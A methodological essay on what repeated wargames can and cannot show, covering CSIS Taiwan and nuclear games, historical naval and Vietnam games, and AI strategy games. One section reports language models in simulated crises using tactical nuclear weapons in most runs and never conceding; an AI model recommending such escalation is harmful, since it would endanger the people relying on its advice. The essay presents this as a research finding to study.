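### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Organisers can use repeated plays well without treating the results as a forecast. For example, *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) reports 24 plays of a CSIS game in which China tries to invade Taiwan in 2026. Players commanded the forces, and rules drawn from past campaigns and weapons tests decided the combat. To find out how many missiles got through a fleet's defences, players rolled a 20-sided die and checked the result against a table based on missile tests and past attacks on ships. Most plays covered about three weeks of war in six turns. The project's staff then judged whether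 Taiwan would keep its autonomy, on a scale from Chinese victory through three grades of stalemate to Chinese defeat.

The team first played a base scenario with the assumptions it considered most likely, and then changed some of them.

| Scenario | Plays | What changed | How the plays ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 | Nothing | Two clear Chinese defeats and a stalemate leaning against China |
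| Pessimistic | 18 or 19 | One American missile could not hit ships at sea. Most plays added at least three other changes, such as late American mobilisation | Three clear Chinese defeats and no clear Chinese success. Most were stalemates, of which three leaned towards China |
| Optimistic | 2 | Four changes in one play and seven in the other, such as access to more Japanese airports | Two clear Chinese defeats |
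| Taiwan stands alone | 1 | No other country intervened | Chinese victory after ten weeks |
| "Ragnarok" | 1 | Japan stayed neutral, and China could stop American bombers | Chinese victory |

The report gives two different counts of the pessimistic plays, and either one takes the total above 24. This would be a serious problem for calculating percentages, but percentages from the series would mean little anyway, because the share of plays that China lost depends partly on which scenarios the team chose to run. The team ran many pessimistic plays and few optimistic ones to test whether its first result held under pessimistic assumptions. If it had done the reverse, China would have lost more often.

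The 24 plays in the series also could not have covered all the possibilities. The team identified 25 uncertain assumptions. If each could take two values, there would be about 33.5 million combinations, and the series would cover less than one in a million of them. Cancian and colleagues therefore describe the results as material for judgement, not as statistical projections.

Repeating the game was most clearly useful for showing that one play was an outlier. In that play, the Chinese player tried to defend China's coast and invade Taiwan at the same time, which had seemed reasonable beforehand, and lost the whole invasion fleet in a single turn. If the team had stopped there, it would have concluded that an invasion was hopeless from the start. In later plays, other Chinese strategies did much better.

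Plays under identical assumptions also differed greatly in their losses. The United States lost 168 aircraft in one of the three base plays and 372 in another. In one of the three, the Chinese team never attacked the bases in Japan. An organiser who had played the base scenario once and a pessimistic scenario once could easily have mistaken a difference between the players for an effect of the changed assumption. Cancian and colleagues give a similar example, in which one set of players fired its missiles as fast as possible and another saved them.

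Outside players also helped to find better strategies. The project's own staff knew the weapons and avoided blunders, but after several plays they tended to settle on a few approaches. Newcomers tried things the staff found unintuitive. Most of these failed, but some were improvements. Several newcomers with experience in the Pacific also pointed out that American submarines are always present in the Philippine Sea, so the team changed the starting forces. Such corrections make the game more realistic, but they mean that the first and last plays used slightly different versions of it.

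"Ragnarok" is a different use of repetition. After many plays without a clear Chinese victory against American intervention, the team deliberately searched for conditions that would produce one. It found that China could win if Japan refused to let American aircraft fight from its bases and American bombers could not launch enough long-range missiles. This turned "China usually loses" into a more useful claim, that China is unlikely to succeed if four conditions hold:

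- Taiwan resists.
- The United States joins quickly with all its forces.
- It can use its bases in Japan.
- It has enough long-range anti-ship missiles.

A reader can check each condition separately, and the claim doesn't depend on how often each scenario was played.

The base scenario assumes that a common American missile, designed to hit targets on land, has some ability to hit moving ships. Public information doesn't settle whether it will have that ability. Removing this assumption turned most quick Chinese defeats into long stalemates. Another thousand plays would measure very precisely how much the assumption changes the outcomes, but finding out whether it is correct would still require testing the missile.

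AI strategy games rely on assumptions, such as how long a company can keep a breakthrough secret or whether inspectors could detect a hidden data centre. Organisers can test whether the ending depends on one of these assumptions by changing it and playing again. If it does, they would know which technical or political question most needs an answer, which may be more useful than the endings.

### Nuclear plays and blockades

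The same group later added nuclear weapons to the game and played it 15 times, with different members of the American national security community each time. Cancian and Heginbotham report in *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan* that three plays ended in a nuclear holocaust. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Chinese forces withdrew from Taiwan in five plays, and that neither side used nuclear weapons in four of those. The Americans used nuclear weapons first in only one play.

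Three in 15 plays is 20%, but the 95% interval for the rate within the game runs from 4% to 48%, even if the plays were fully independent. Cancian (2025) says in *What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* that the frequency of nuclear use in the plays did not reflect its probability in a real conflict. The players acted as military commanders, whom political leaders might hold back in a real war.

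He draws a stronger conclusion about weapons policy, that a larger American arsenal would not deter China better. Seven Chinese teams used nuclear weapons, and he reports that the size of the American arsenal made no difference to their decisions. That finding appears to rest on the reasons the teams gave, since the article describes no comparison between games with larger and smaller American arsenals. Those reasons are evidence about how informed Americans think a Chinese commander would reason. Playing half the games with a larger arsenal would have tested whether its size affected what the teams did.

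A third series, on a Chinese blockade, shows why the number of plays in a headline can be misleading. Cancian and Heginbotham, in *Lights Out?*, report 26 plays and conclude that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain. Players could escalate without limits in only five of them, according to the version reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). The other 21 can show how many ships get through at a given level of violence, but not how often people would choose a higher level. Even if players had escalated in all five free plays, the true rate of escalation could be as low as 48%.

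### Games that language models play in bulk

Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, built Snow Globe, a system in which language models play the leaders and another model, the facilitator, writes a story of what results from the leaders' plans. In one test, two invented countries dispute a province. The researchers told each leader either to avoid war at all costs or to pursue national aims even if that meant war, and ran each combination of instructions 20 times.

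| Instructions to the two leaders | Plays with armed conflict |
|---|---|
| Both avoid war | 1 of 20 |
| One avoids war, one accepts it | 4 of 20 |
| Both accept war | 14 of 20 |

The rise from 1 to 14 is far too large to be luck. It is also close to what the instructions asked for, so the result mainly confirms that the models followed them. Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much trust in the raw probabilities, but think that repeated runs can show how policies and personalities affect outcomes. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), a later article in the CIA's journal, lists running many automated games "to anticipate possible outcomes" among the system's uses, which is closer to forecasting.

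The article also describes a bias that repetition would hide. One small model, Mistral 7B, often leaned towards diplomatic negotiation even when that contradicted its assigned personality. A thousand plays with that model would produce a stable rate of peace, but the stability would be falsely reassuring. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a very precise weight that is always too high.

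Other models seem to lean the opposite way. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne had advanced models lead opposing states through a nuclear crisis over several turns. League and Dawson report that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of his simulations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), threats provoked escalation more often than they made the other side yield. The models sometimes reduced the violence under pressure, but they never made concessions or withdrew.

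League and Dawson expected similar results when they ran their own game, but got them only in the last of three versions. In the first, the two states set their own aims and avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one side had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states avoided both war and demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson instructed that side to settle the border dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed. They suspect that the escalation comes more from the game's objective than from the model's disposition. They admit that they ran each version too few times to show this, particularly since their models could write any move while Payne's chose from a menu.

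Payne's 95% and their off-ramps could thus both be accurate, each for its own game. If so, neither shows how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. Smaller changes also affect results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed a model's decisions, and work in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

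The most direct policy use of bulk play so far comes from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington. Its work began with a single exercise in which 15 people played out a war over Taiwan in 2030. The foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* describes that exercise as giving "strong directional evidence" that, among other things, nuclear escalation could be kept below a large-scale exchange. However, escalation can stay contained in one play of a game even if it would run out of control in nearly all others.

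In *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, Keay and Peters (2026) then had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 simulate the war 100 times for each of several scenarios. A single copy of the model controlled both sides. Its instructions contained an analytical framework and data from the human exercise, and conditions such as the strength of alliances and each side's willingness to take risks varied from run to run.

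| Outcome | Baseline | Larger American theatre nuclear arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese victory | 32% | 19% |
| American victory | 21% | 35% |
| Negotiated settlement | 24% | 31% |
| China uses nuclear weapons first | about 15% | about 10% |

Keay and Peters conclude that the United States needs a larger and more varied arsenal of such weapons, the opposite of what Cancian concluded from 15 human plays. The hundred runs per scenario don't outweigh the 15 plays, because all the runs come from one model, one framework and one exercise, and may count as little more than one observation about the world. The runs also can't confirm the human exercise, because the model had the exercise's data from the start.

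Even within the simulation, the evidence for deterrence is weak. If the larger arsenal had no effect on China's first use of nuclear weapons, chance alone would still produce a gap as large as the one between 15% and 10% in more than a quarter of such comparisons. The shift in who wins is less likely to be due to chance, but a framework that links more theatre weapons to more leverage could produce it whether or not that link holds in reality.

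Playing a game many times gives stronger evidence when the study is about the models themselves. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) varies features that international relations scholars consider important, such as the number of powers, the length of the game and whether players can communicate. Its stated aim is to test how models respond, and it does not claim that they mirror human decision-makers or states. If governments take advice from these models, how the models behave matters whether or not a president would behave the same way.

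The enlarged version of *Human vs. Machine*, with 214 national security experts, found considerable high-level agreement between experts and simulated teams, but also differences in their behaviour. The simulated discussions maintained what the article calls a "farcical harmony". This is a serious defect for AI strategy games, because much of their value comes from teams that argue, misunderstand one another and split.

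### Crossing facilitators, rules and players

A crossed design can show, at least in part, where a result comes from, which repetition alone can't do, whether people or models play. In this design, organisers combine every value of one factor with every value of the others. For an AI strategy game, the factors most worth crossing are the facilitator, the rules and the kind of player.

Suppose organisers want to know why governments that are behind attack the leader. They might write two sets of rules. Under the first, a team wins by deploying the most advanced AI, and everyone knows which turn is the last. Under the second, deployment earns no reward and the game ends at an unpredictable point. They might also recruit two kinds of player, government officials and AI researchers. Twelve facilitators, chosen because they disagree about AI and politics, would each run all four combinations of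 rules and players once, in random order.

That makes 48 plays, which at four hours each would take 192 hours, about as long as the 43 plays of Intelligence Rising. Recruiting the players would be harder, because nobody should play twice. Organisers would randomly assign players of each kind to a facilitator and a set of rules.

| Comparison | What it would reveal | What a large difference would suggest |
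|---|---|---|
| The same rules and kind of player under different facilitators | How much of the result is the facilitator's judgement | The attack rate says more about who ran the game than about governments |
| The same facilitators and kind of player under different rules | How much the designers' rewards and time limits produce | Attacks are partly a response to the scoring or the last turn |
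| The same facilitators and rules with different kinds of player | How much depends on the beliefs and experience that people bring | Observers should ask which group knows more about the decision in question |
| The spread among facilitators under each set of rules | Whether some rules leave the facilitator less room | Organisers should prefer the tighter rules, or publish the rulings made under the looser ones |

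Each facilitator would run both sets of rules, so one who favours attacks would do so under both, and the bias would largely cancel out in the comparison. The same plays would also serve all the comparisons, whereas a separate experiment for each factor would take far more plays for the same precision.

Suppose that attacks occur in 75% of plays under the first rules and 25% under the second, whoever runs the game and whoever plays. An observer could then say that rewards for deployment and a known ending make players attack. Finding out whether real governments face such rewards would take evidence from outside the game, but that is a much better question than whether the game "shows" that governments attack. If attacks instead occurred in about half the plays under all conditions, the scoring, the choice of facilitator and the kind of player would each be a less likely explanation, and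 the situation itself or a belief shared by everyone in the experiment would be a more likely one.

With 48 plays, 24 under each set of rules, a gap of less than about 28 percentage points could easily be luck. Four plays are too few to judge any single facilitator, but the results from all twelve facilitators would show whether the choice of facilitator matters. If it didn't, and attacks occurred half the time, only one or two of the twelve would be likely to see attacks in all four of their plays or in none. If six did, that would be strong evidence that results depend on the facilitator, and it would give organisers their first real estimate of the correlation that had to be assumed in the calculation for Intelligence Rising. This check would matter most for findings that depend on only a few rulings, as Epstein counted them.

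The experiment can't show the effect of anything that all 48 plays share. If both sets of rules assume that one system can give its owner a permanent advantage, the experiment will never show what happens when that assumption is false. To test that, a second team would have to design a game from different assumptions about how AI develops. A different design could change the results considerably, as wargames about Taiwan suggest. The CSIS games usually ended in Chinese failure, while public accounts of classified Pentagon games suggest much worse results for the United States. Cancian and colleagues attribute the difference partly to facilitators' judgement and partly to games that stop after the first few days, when the defenders are weakest.

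Language models could help organisers of AI strategy games choose which rules to vary in combination. League and Dawson propose an experiment with one fixed model and one scenario, in which half the runs offer a menu of moves and half allow any move. Within each half, players would either choose their own aims or receive them from the game. League and Dawson estimate that this would take only a few hundred runs. Organisers could screen a dozen rules in the same way and save the human plays for the two or three that change the endings most. This could miss a rule that affects people but not models, so it would be sensible to include at least one rule that made little difference in the model runs but that experienced facilitators consider important.

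## How game results compare with what later happened

Repeated play alone can't show whether the assumptions that every play of a game shares are true, but later events sometimes can. Historians have compared several famous wargames with the wars that followed, and people who defend games as forecasts usually start with these cases.

### The US Navy's games against Japan

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College taught mainly through games. *The Wrong Conclusions*, a U.S. Naval Institute essay on the strategic thinking of the period, counts 136 strategic games, 127 of them about defeating Japan.

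In 1960, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the Pacific Fleet during the war, told students at the Naval War College that officers there had played out the war with Japan in games so often, and in so many ways, that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, describes the remark as part of a myth about the games. Brightman and Dewey think people have misread it as praise for the games' predictions, and that the games were valuable because officers worked through problems together.

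In the early games, the American fleet sailed from Hawaii in one body to relieve the Philippines, expecting a decisive battleship battle with the Japanese there. The Japanese teams attacked it on the way with torpedoes and submarines, and fewer ships arrived each year. In the 1933 game, only 46% of the battleships and 25% of the cruisers survived the crossing. The naval historian Norman Friedman, writing for the Hoover Institution, says that an evaluator's comments on that game led the head of the Navy to revise the war plan into a slower advance from island to island, which the Navy carried out in 1943–45.

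| In the games and plans of the 1920s and 1930s | In the war |
|---|---|
| Japan waits in the western Pacific for the American fleet | Japan attacked Hawaii and other targets across the Pacific in December 1941 |
| Fleets of battleships fight the decisive battle | Aircraft carriers fought the decisive battle at Midway |
| Submarines mainly attack warships | American submarines sank more than half of the merchant tonnage that Japan lost |
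| The fleet loses over half its battleships if it sails straight to the Philippines | The Navy did not try it |
| The advance goes through Eniwetok, Ponape, Truk, Yap and Peleliu (two games in 1938) | American forces captured Eniwetok and Peleliu and bypassed the other three |

The U.S. Naval Institute essay concludes that most of the games' conclusions proved incorrect. The first three rows support this, although naval planners in general held the view of submarines that Powers describes in the *International Journal of Naval History*. But the most useful result, the losses on the way to the Philippines, was a conditional forecast of what would happen if the fleet sailed directly. The Navy changed its plan, so events could not show whether the forecast was right. The same is true of any game's warning that people heed.

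The games missed the attack on Hawaii because they began with Japan waiting, which American officers considered its correct strategy. Repeating the games 127 times did not correct this assumption. The Navy had already carried out a mock carrier raid on Pearl Harbor in 1932, in an exercise with real ships.

Nimitz's remark is more credible as a claim about what was possible. After so many games, officers had probably seen something like most of the war's events, but the games didn't necessarily show which events were likely. In *The Medium Is the Message*, Rubel (2019) credits the games with making the officer corps more open to exploration and criticism, a benefit that didn't depend on accurate forecasts.

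The college's surviving records also include 106 purely tactical games, 52 of them against Britain. Nobody counts those 52 as failed predictions, because Britain had the strongest fleet to practise against and few officers expected to fight it. By the same reasoning, a game against Japan isn't a successful prediction just because a war with Japan followed.

### The Japanese games before Midway

Before the Battle of Midway, the Japanese Navy's staff rehearsed the operation as a game. The junior officer commanding the American side stationed ships northeast of the island. According to Rubel, Admiral Yamamoto's staff ignored the move because they did not think Nimitz would be so far-sighted or aggressive. In June 1942, American carriers were waiting northeast of Midway, and their aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

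The ambush the player chose was open to the Americans, and a staff that took it seriously could have sent more scouts to look for the American carriers. But the player can't have chosen it for the same reason as Nimitz, who knew of the Japanese plan from American codebreakers. The Japanese planners did not know their plan had been discovered. The staff could learn from this one play that an ambush was possible, but not how probable it was.

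According to officers' accounts after the war, an umpire's dice in these games gave American bombers from Midway nine hits, enough to sink two Japanese carriers. Rear Admiral Ugaki, who was directing the game, reduced the hits to three, which left one carrier sunk, and that carrier later returned to play. In the real battle, bombers from the island hit no carriers, so Ugaki's ruling was closer than the dice to the actual result of the bombing, although the story is usually told as one of a suppressed warning. The dice were closer to the actual carrier losses.

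Anyone scoring a game against later events has to decide beforehand whether the cause must match or only the result. For example, they might have to decide whether an AI strategy game in which China steals an American model counts as correct if an employee sells China the model instead.

*Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow*, published by the online maritime security forum CIMSEC, reports that Japanese officers, unlike their German teachers, came to use insights from games as evidence and credited games with their success in the 1904–05 war against Russia. The Japanese Navy therefore already took games unusually seriously when its staff ignored a correct warning, but the staff still chose which results to believe.

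### The Sigma games on Vietnam

The strongest case for games as forecasts is Sigma, a series that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's wargaming agency ran between 1962 and 1967. Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run. The players included McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force.

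The archive record of the Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a four-day, two-move game played in April 1964 by three teams of about 15 people. One team represented the United States and South Vietnam, another North Vietnam and its allies in the South, the Viet Cong, and the third China. According to the Hoover Institution, the teams submitted their military and political actions as messages, and a control team of experts assessed the moves and updated the scenario. The experts relied on their own judgment rather than fixed rules.

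The games repeatedly led to the conclusions that bombing would not make North Vietnam give in, that American troops would stay for a long time once they arrived, and that American public opinion would matter. In 1962, the team playing the Viet Cong said it aimed to win even if that took years, while the American team seemed to aim only to avoid losing.

*1964 U.S. War Game an Accurate Forecast of Failure in Vietnam* (Kempster, 1985), a *Los Angeles Times* article, describes a game held a few months before sustained American bombing began. General Earle Wheeler, then the Army's chief of staff, led the North Vietnamese team, which responded to American bombing by sending more troops south. When the game ended, the Americans were still bombing and South Vietnam's position was getting worse.

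Events followed much the same course as the games. Sustained bombing began in March 1965, and the Marines landed at Da Nang that month. The United States had about 500,000 troops in Vietnam by the end of 1967, a number that had come up in the games, and the South fell in 1975. According to the Hoover Institution's account of a 2024 event about the games, they also gave accurate dates for the start of the bombing and the Da Nang landing.

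These matches are impressively close, but several facts weaken the evidence that playing the games produced the foresight. Robert Johnson, the State Department official who led the study that included Wheeler's game, reported that his committee doubted from the start that bombing would work, so the game strengthened a belief its organisers already held.

Others reached similar conclusions without playing the games. Researchers at RAND interviewed nearly 150 captured Viet Cong fighters and defectors and concluded that the United States faced a highly motivated enemy. In *The US Decision To Go Big*, a history published by the CIA, Ford says that the intelligence estimates of the time don't look too bad in retrospect. We could credit the games with special foresight only if we knew that they did better than these analysts.

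The dates are probably the weakest evidence. According to Ford, senior officials were already planning action against North Vietnam, so people who knew those plans could put realistic dates into a scenario. Some of Sigma's players also later helped make the decisions they were acting out, an advantage that most AI strategy games lack.

Some people who disliked the results attacked the method. LeMay thought the games gave too little weight to airpower, and Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, thought they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. They reasonably complained that the umpires' beliefs had shaped the results, since the umpires judged freely. Results that only repeat the umpires' beliefs have no value as independent evidence, but they can still be true. In this case, the umpires' beliefs about bombing turned out to be more accurate than the critics'.

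The government went ahead with the bombing, so the Sigma warning can be compared with what happened. Johnson thought the president had probably read the findings of his own study, while Schneider and Ganz found no evidence that the games' results went beyond McNamara. Schneider warns against judging a game's quality by how accurately it predicted events.

### Why remembered successes mislead

People often cite the interwar games, Midway and Sigma because something in them matched later events. Organisers have run a great many other games since the 1920s, but there is no public list of them, many were secret, and others left no report. The organisers' own verdicts are little help, since Rubel found it hard to think of any recent game that had not been declared a success.

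Suppose organisers played 1,000 games about possible wars, and 10% of them closely matched later events. If people remember 80% of the matches and 5% of the failures, they will remember 80 matches and 45 failures, so the games will seem 64% accurate. If 50% of the games had matched, they would seem 94% accurate. Both records look good, although the games in the second case matched events five times as often. If people forgot all the failures, both records would look 100% accurate, and the remembered cases would provide no evidence about the games' accuracy.

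Loose matching can also make a game look more accurate than it was. In a 1929 game at Newport, American troops landed in the Philippines in October, as they did in 1944. But the game landing was on Luzon rather than Leyte, and a landing in the Philippines was the purpose of the plan. A game produces hundreds of details, and a reader who knows how the war went can usually find a few that fit.

### The pace of AI progress, and the start-ups nobody played

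AI strategy games are recent enough for people to keep full records, but so far the comparisons with later events come mostly from the designers. The best-known match is the speed of progress in Intelligence Rising, which its designers set faster than they expected. They did this to surprise players and to keep the world's politics familiar throughout the game, not to persuade anyone that the pace was accurate. By 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues found, "to our chagrin", that this pace had been more accurate than their real estimates.

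The designers set the pace of progress before play began, so this match is evidence that they had underestimated progress, not evidence about the value of playing. They cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which both AI experts and professional forecasters underestimated AI benchmark results on the questions that came due in 2024 and 2025, which means that deliberately exaggerating the consensus would have worked well in those years.

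The game's clearest miss also came from its design. Its company teams represented large companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Tencent, while start-ups appeared only as outside shocks. By 2024, small companies were leading the most innovative work, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game simulates this poorly. The designers had picked Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and they assumed the partnership would last. Nobody played OpenAI or Anthropic, so no player could discover that such a company might lead. The attack on Hawaii was missing from the Newport games for a similar reason.

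The designers claim partial credit for anticipating ChatGPT. They did not predict it specifically, but the game included AI products that suddenly became popular. A successful translation app or image generator would also have fitted that description, so the match is weak.

Even the one assumption with a date is difficult to score. The plays assumed that chip production in Arizona would begin in 2026 or 2027, and the study, written in 2024, gave 2028 as a more realistic date. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, started volume production at its first Arizona plant around the end of 2024 and planned more advanced plants for later. Both estimates were therefore too late if they referred to any chip production, but they could be about right for the more advanced plants.

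### Storylines and events up to December 2026

The recurring storylines of Intelligence Rising come from games played through July 2024, so they can be compared with almost two and a half years of later events. The most relevant are the companies' restricted releases, the US government's control of some model releases, the theft of AI secrets, and talks about slowing down.

| Storyline in the plays | Events | Can it be scored? |
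|---|---|---|
| No team delays its most advanced system over safety | Companies restricted some releases in 2026 | Not yet, because the storyline is about the final system |
| American companies keep the final decision on deployment | The US government took control of some releases in 2026 | Not yet, for the same reason, but the events point the other way |
| Governments react late | The same government action | No, because almost any policy can count as late |
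| Teams steal model weights or research secrets | The US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer in 2024 | Only if the storyline specifies who steals what |
| Cooperation is hard, and parties to agreements cheat | People in the industry talked about slowing down | No, because both success and failure in the talks would fit |
| A change to a Republican president upsets earlier policy | President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI in January 2025 | Yes, and it matched |
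| China invades Taiwan, in about a third of the most recent plays | No invasion | Yes, but it is too early |

A restricted release is not a fair test of the finding that no team delayed over safety. That finding concerns a system at the top of the game's technology tree, and deploying it ends the contest. Companies that restricted a release in 2026 went on competing to build the next model. Restricted releases also predate the 43 plays. In 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse. A fair test would need a company that believed it had a decisive system and had a specific reason to think the system was unsafe.

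The game's portrayal of American politics fits government control of releases less well. In the plays, when Washington partnered with AI companies, the companies often kept the final say on deployment. The government team very rarely used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private firms, and the facilitators attributed this to the companies' wealth and influence. Real officials were willing to intervene in releases well before the last stage. That is some evidence against the facilitators' explanation, although it doesn't show who would decide about a final system.

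Theft is the storyline that people are most likely to call a success. The Justice Department accused the engineer Linwei Ding of stealing Google's AI trade secrets while secretly working for Chinese companies. That case doesn't test the specific claim in the games, which was that one side would copy the other's weights or key methods late in a race and that this would change who was ahead. Rivals stole industrial secrets long before AI, so more theft was easy to forecast. Some thefts will remain secret, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that the storyline was wrong.

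The AI Futures Project's exercise is easier to check because it opens in April 2027 with China already holding a stolen American model. Within a few months, people will be able to see whether anything like that has happened by that date. But the date comes from the *AI 2027* scenario, so the check will test the forecast behind the exercise rather than anything the players did.

Talks about slowing down fit nearly every version of the cooperation storyline. If the talks fail, that is consistent with cooperation being hard. If they produce a treaty, the storyline allows for a few, and if the treaty holds, one can say that nobody has cheated yet. Such talks were also not hard to foresee, since thousands of people had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause.

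The change of president in 2025 is the best match. The facilitators had observed that a Republican successor to a Democratic president usually disrupted earlier agreements, and the new president revoked the main federal order on AI on his first day. However, the Republican Party's platform had already promised to revoke the order in July 2024, the month of the last play, so someone who had read the platform could have made the same forecast with more confidence without playing the game.

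The absence of a war over Taiwan counts only slightly against the game. If the real chance of an invasion over a 12-year play were one in three, spread evenly over the years, there would still be a 92% chance of two and a half years without one. If the real chance were 3%, that figure would be 99%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 0.93. Military attacks also tended to come late in the plays, which makes the quiet period even weaker evidence against the game.

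### A fair test

Nearly all of these comparisons have the same defect. Someone who already knew what had happened went back to a loosely worded storyline and judged whether it fitted. Organisers could avoid this with the methods that forecasting tournaments use:

1. Before the first play, they publish a list of questions with dates and conditions. For example, will any government state publicly before 2030 that another country has stolen the weights of an AI model? Someone who has no stake in the game writes the questions, so that the organisers can't choose only the easy ones.
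2. They recruit people with similar knowledge and assign them at random to play the game, to read its main arguments on paper, or to do neither.
3. Everyone gives a probability for each question before the session and again afterwards.
4. A panel of experienced forecasters who have not played answers the same questions on the same day.
5. When the dates arrive, the organisers score every forecast and publish all the scores, including those for plays that nobody remembers.

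A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Lower scores are better. For example, a player might give a theft a 20% chance before the game and 35% afterwards. If the theft happens, the score improves from 0.64 to 0.42. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.04 to 0.12. A vivid game that made players more confident in events that never happened would therefore worsen their average score.

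The organisers could also treat the game's results as a forecast. If a third of plays contain an invasion of Taiwan, the forecast is 33%, which they can score alongside everyone else's. Rubel and other wargamers who think games can't predict would expect it to do badly. An improvement in the players' own forecasts would not contradict their view.

Conditional questions are necessary because people may act on a warning. The organisers could ask whether, if the United States and China sign an agreement to limit AI training, either side will accuse the other of cheating within two years. If they never sign one, nobody scores the question. This would protect the test from the problem with the 1933 naval game, but the organisers would have to write many questions to be sure of scoring some.

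Comparing players' forecasts with non-players' would take many questions. If players' average Brier score were 0.18 and non-players' 0.20 (lower is better), and the difference typically varied by about 0.1 from one question to the next, a study would need roughly 200 unrelated questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Most of the questions would have to resolve within two or three years, so they would cover matters like export controls and company partnerships. Players who did well on them would deserve somewhat more trust about the last turn of an AI race, but nobody could score their judgments about that turn in time to use the result.

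As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test like this for an AI strategy game. The 2022 tournament scored forecasts about AI but involved no game. Green's role-play experiments could be compared with real outcomes, but they covered single decisions in past conflicts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate study that uses surveys and interviews to measure how Intelligence Rising influences its players. That study could show whether players' beliefs change, but not whether their new beliefs are more accurate.

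An easier partial test could use existing records. The facilitators wrote accounts of 17 plays soon after they ended, and the dates covered by the early turns of the oldest ones have now passed. Judges could compare those turns, and written scenarios from the same years, with what happened, without knowing which came from a game. Details such as dice rolls and team names would have to be removed first. With so few accounts, the test could detect only a large difference, but it would at least cover every recorded play instead of the ones that people remember.
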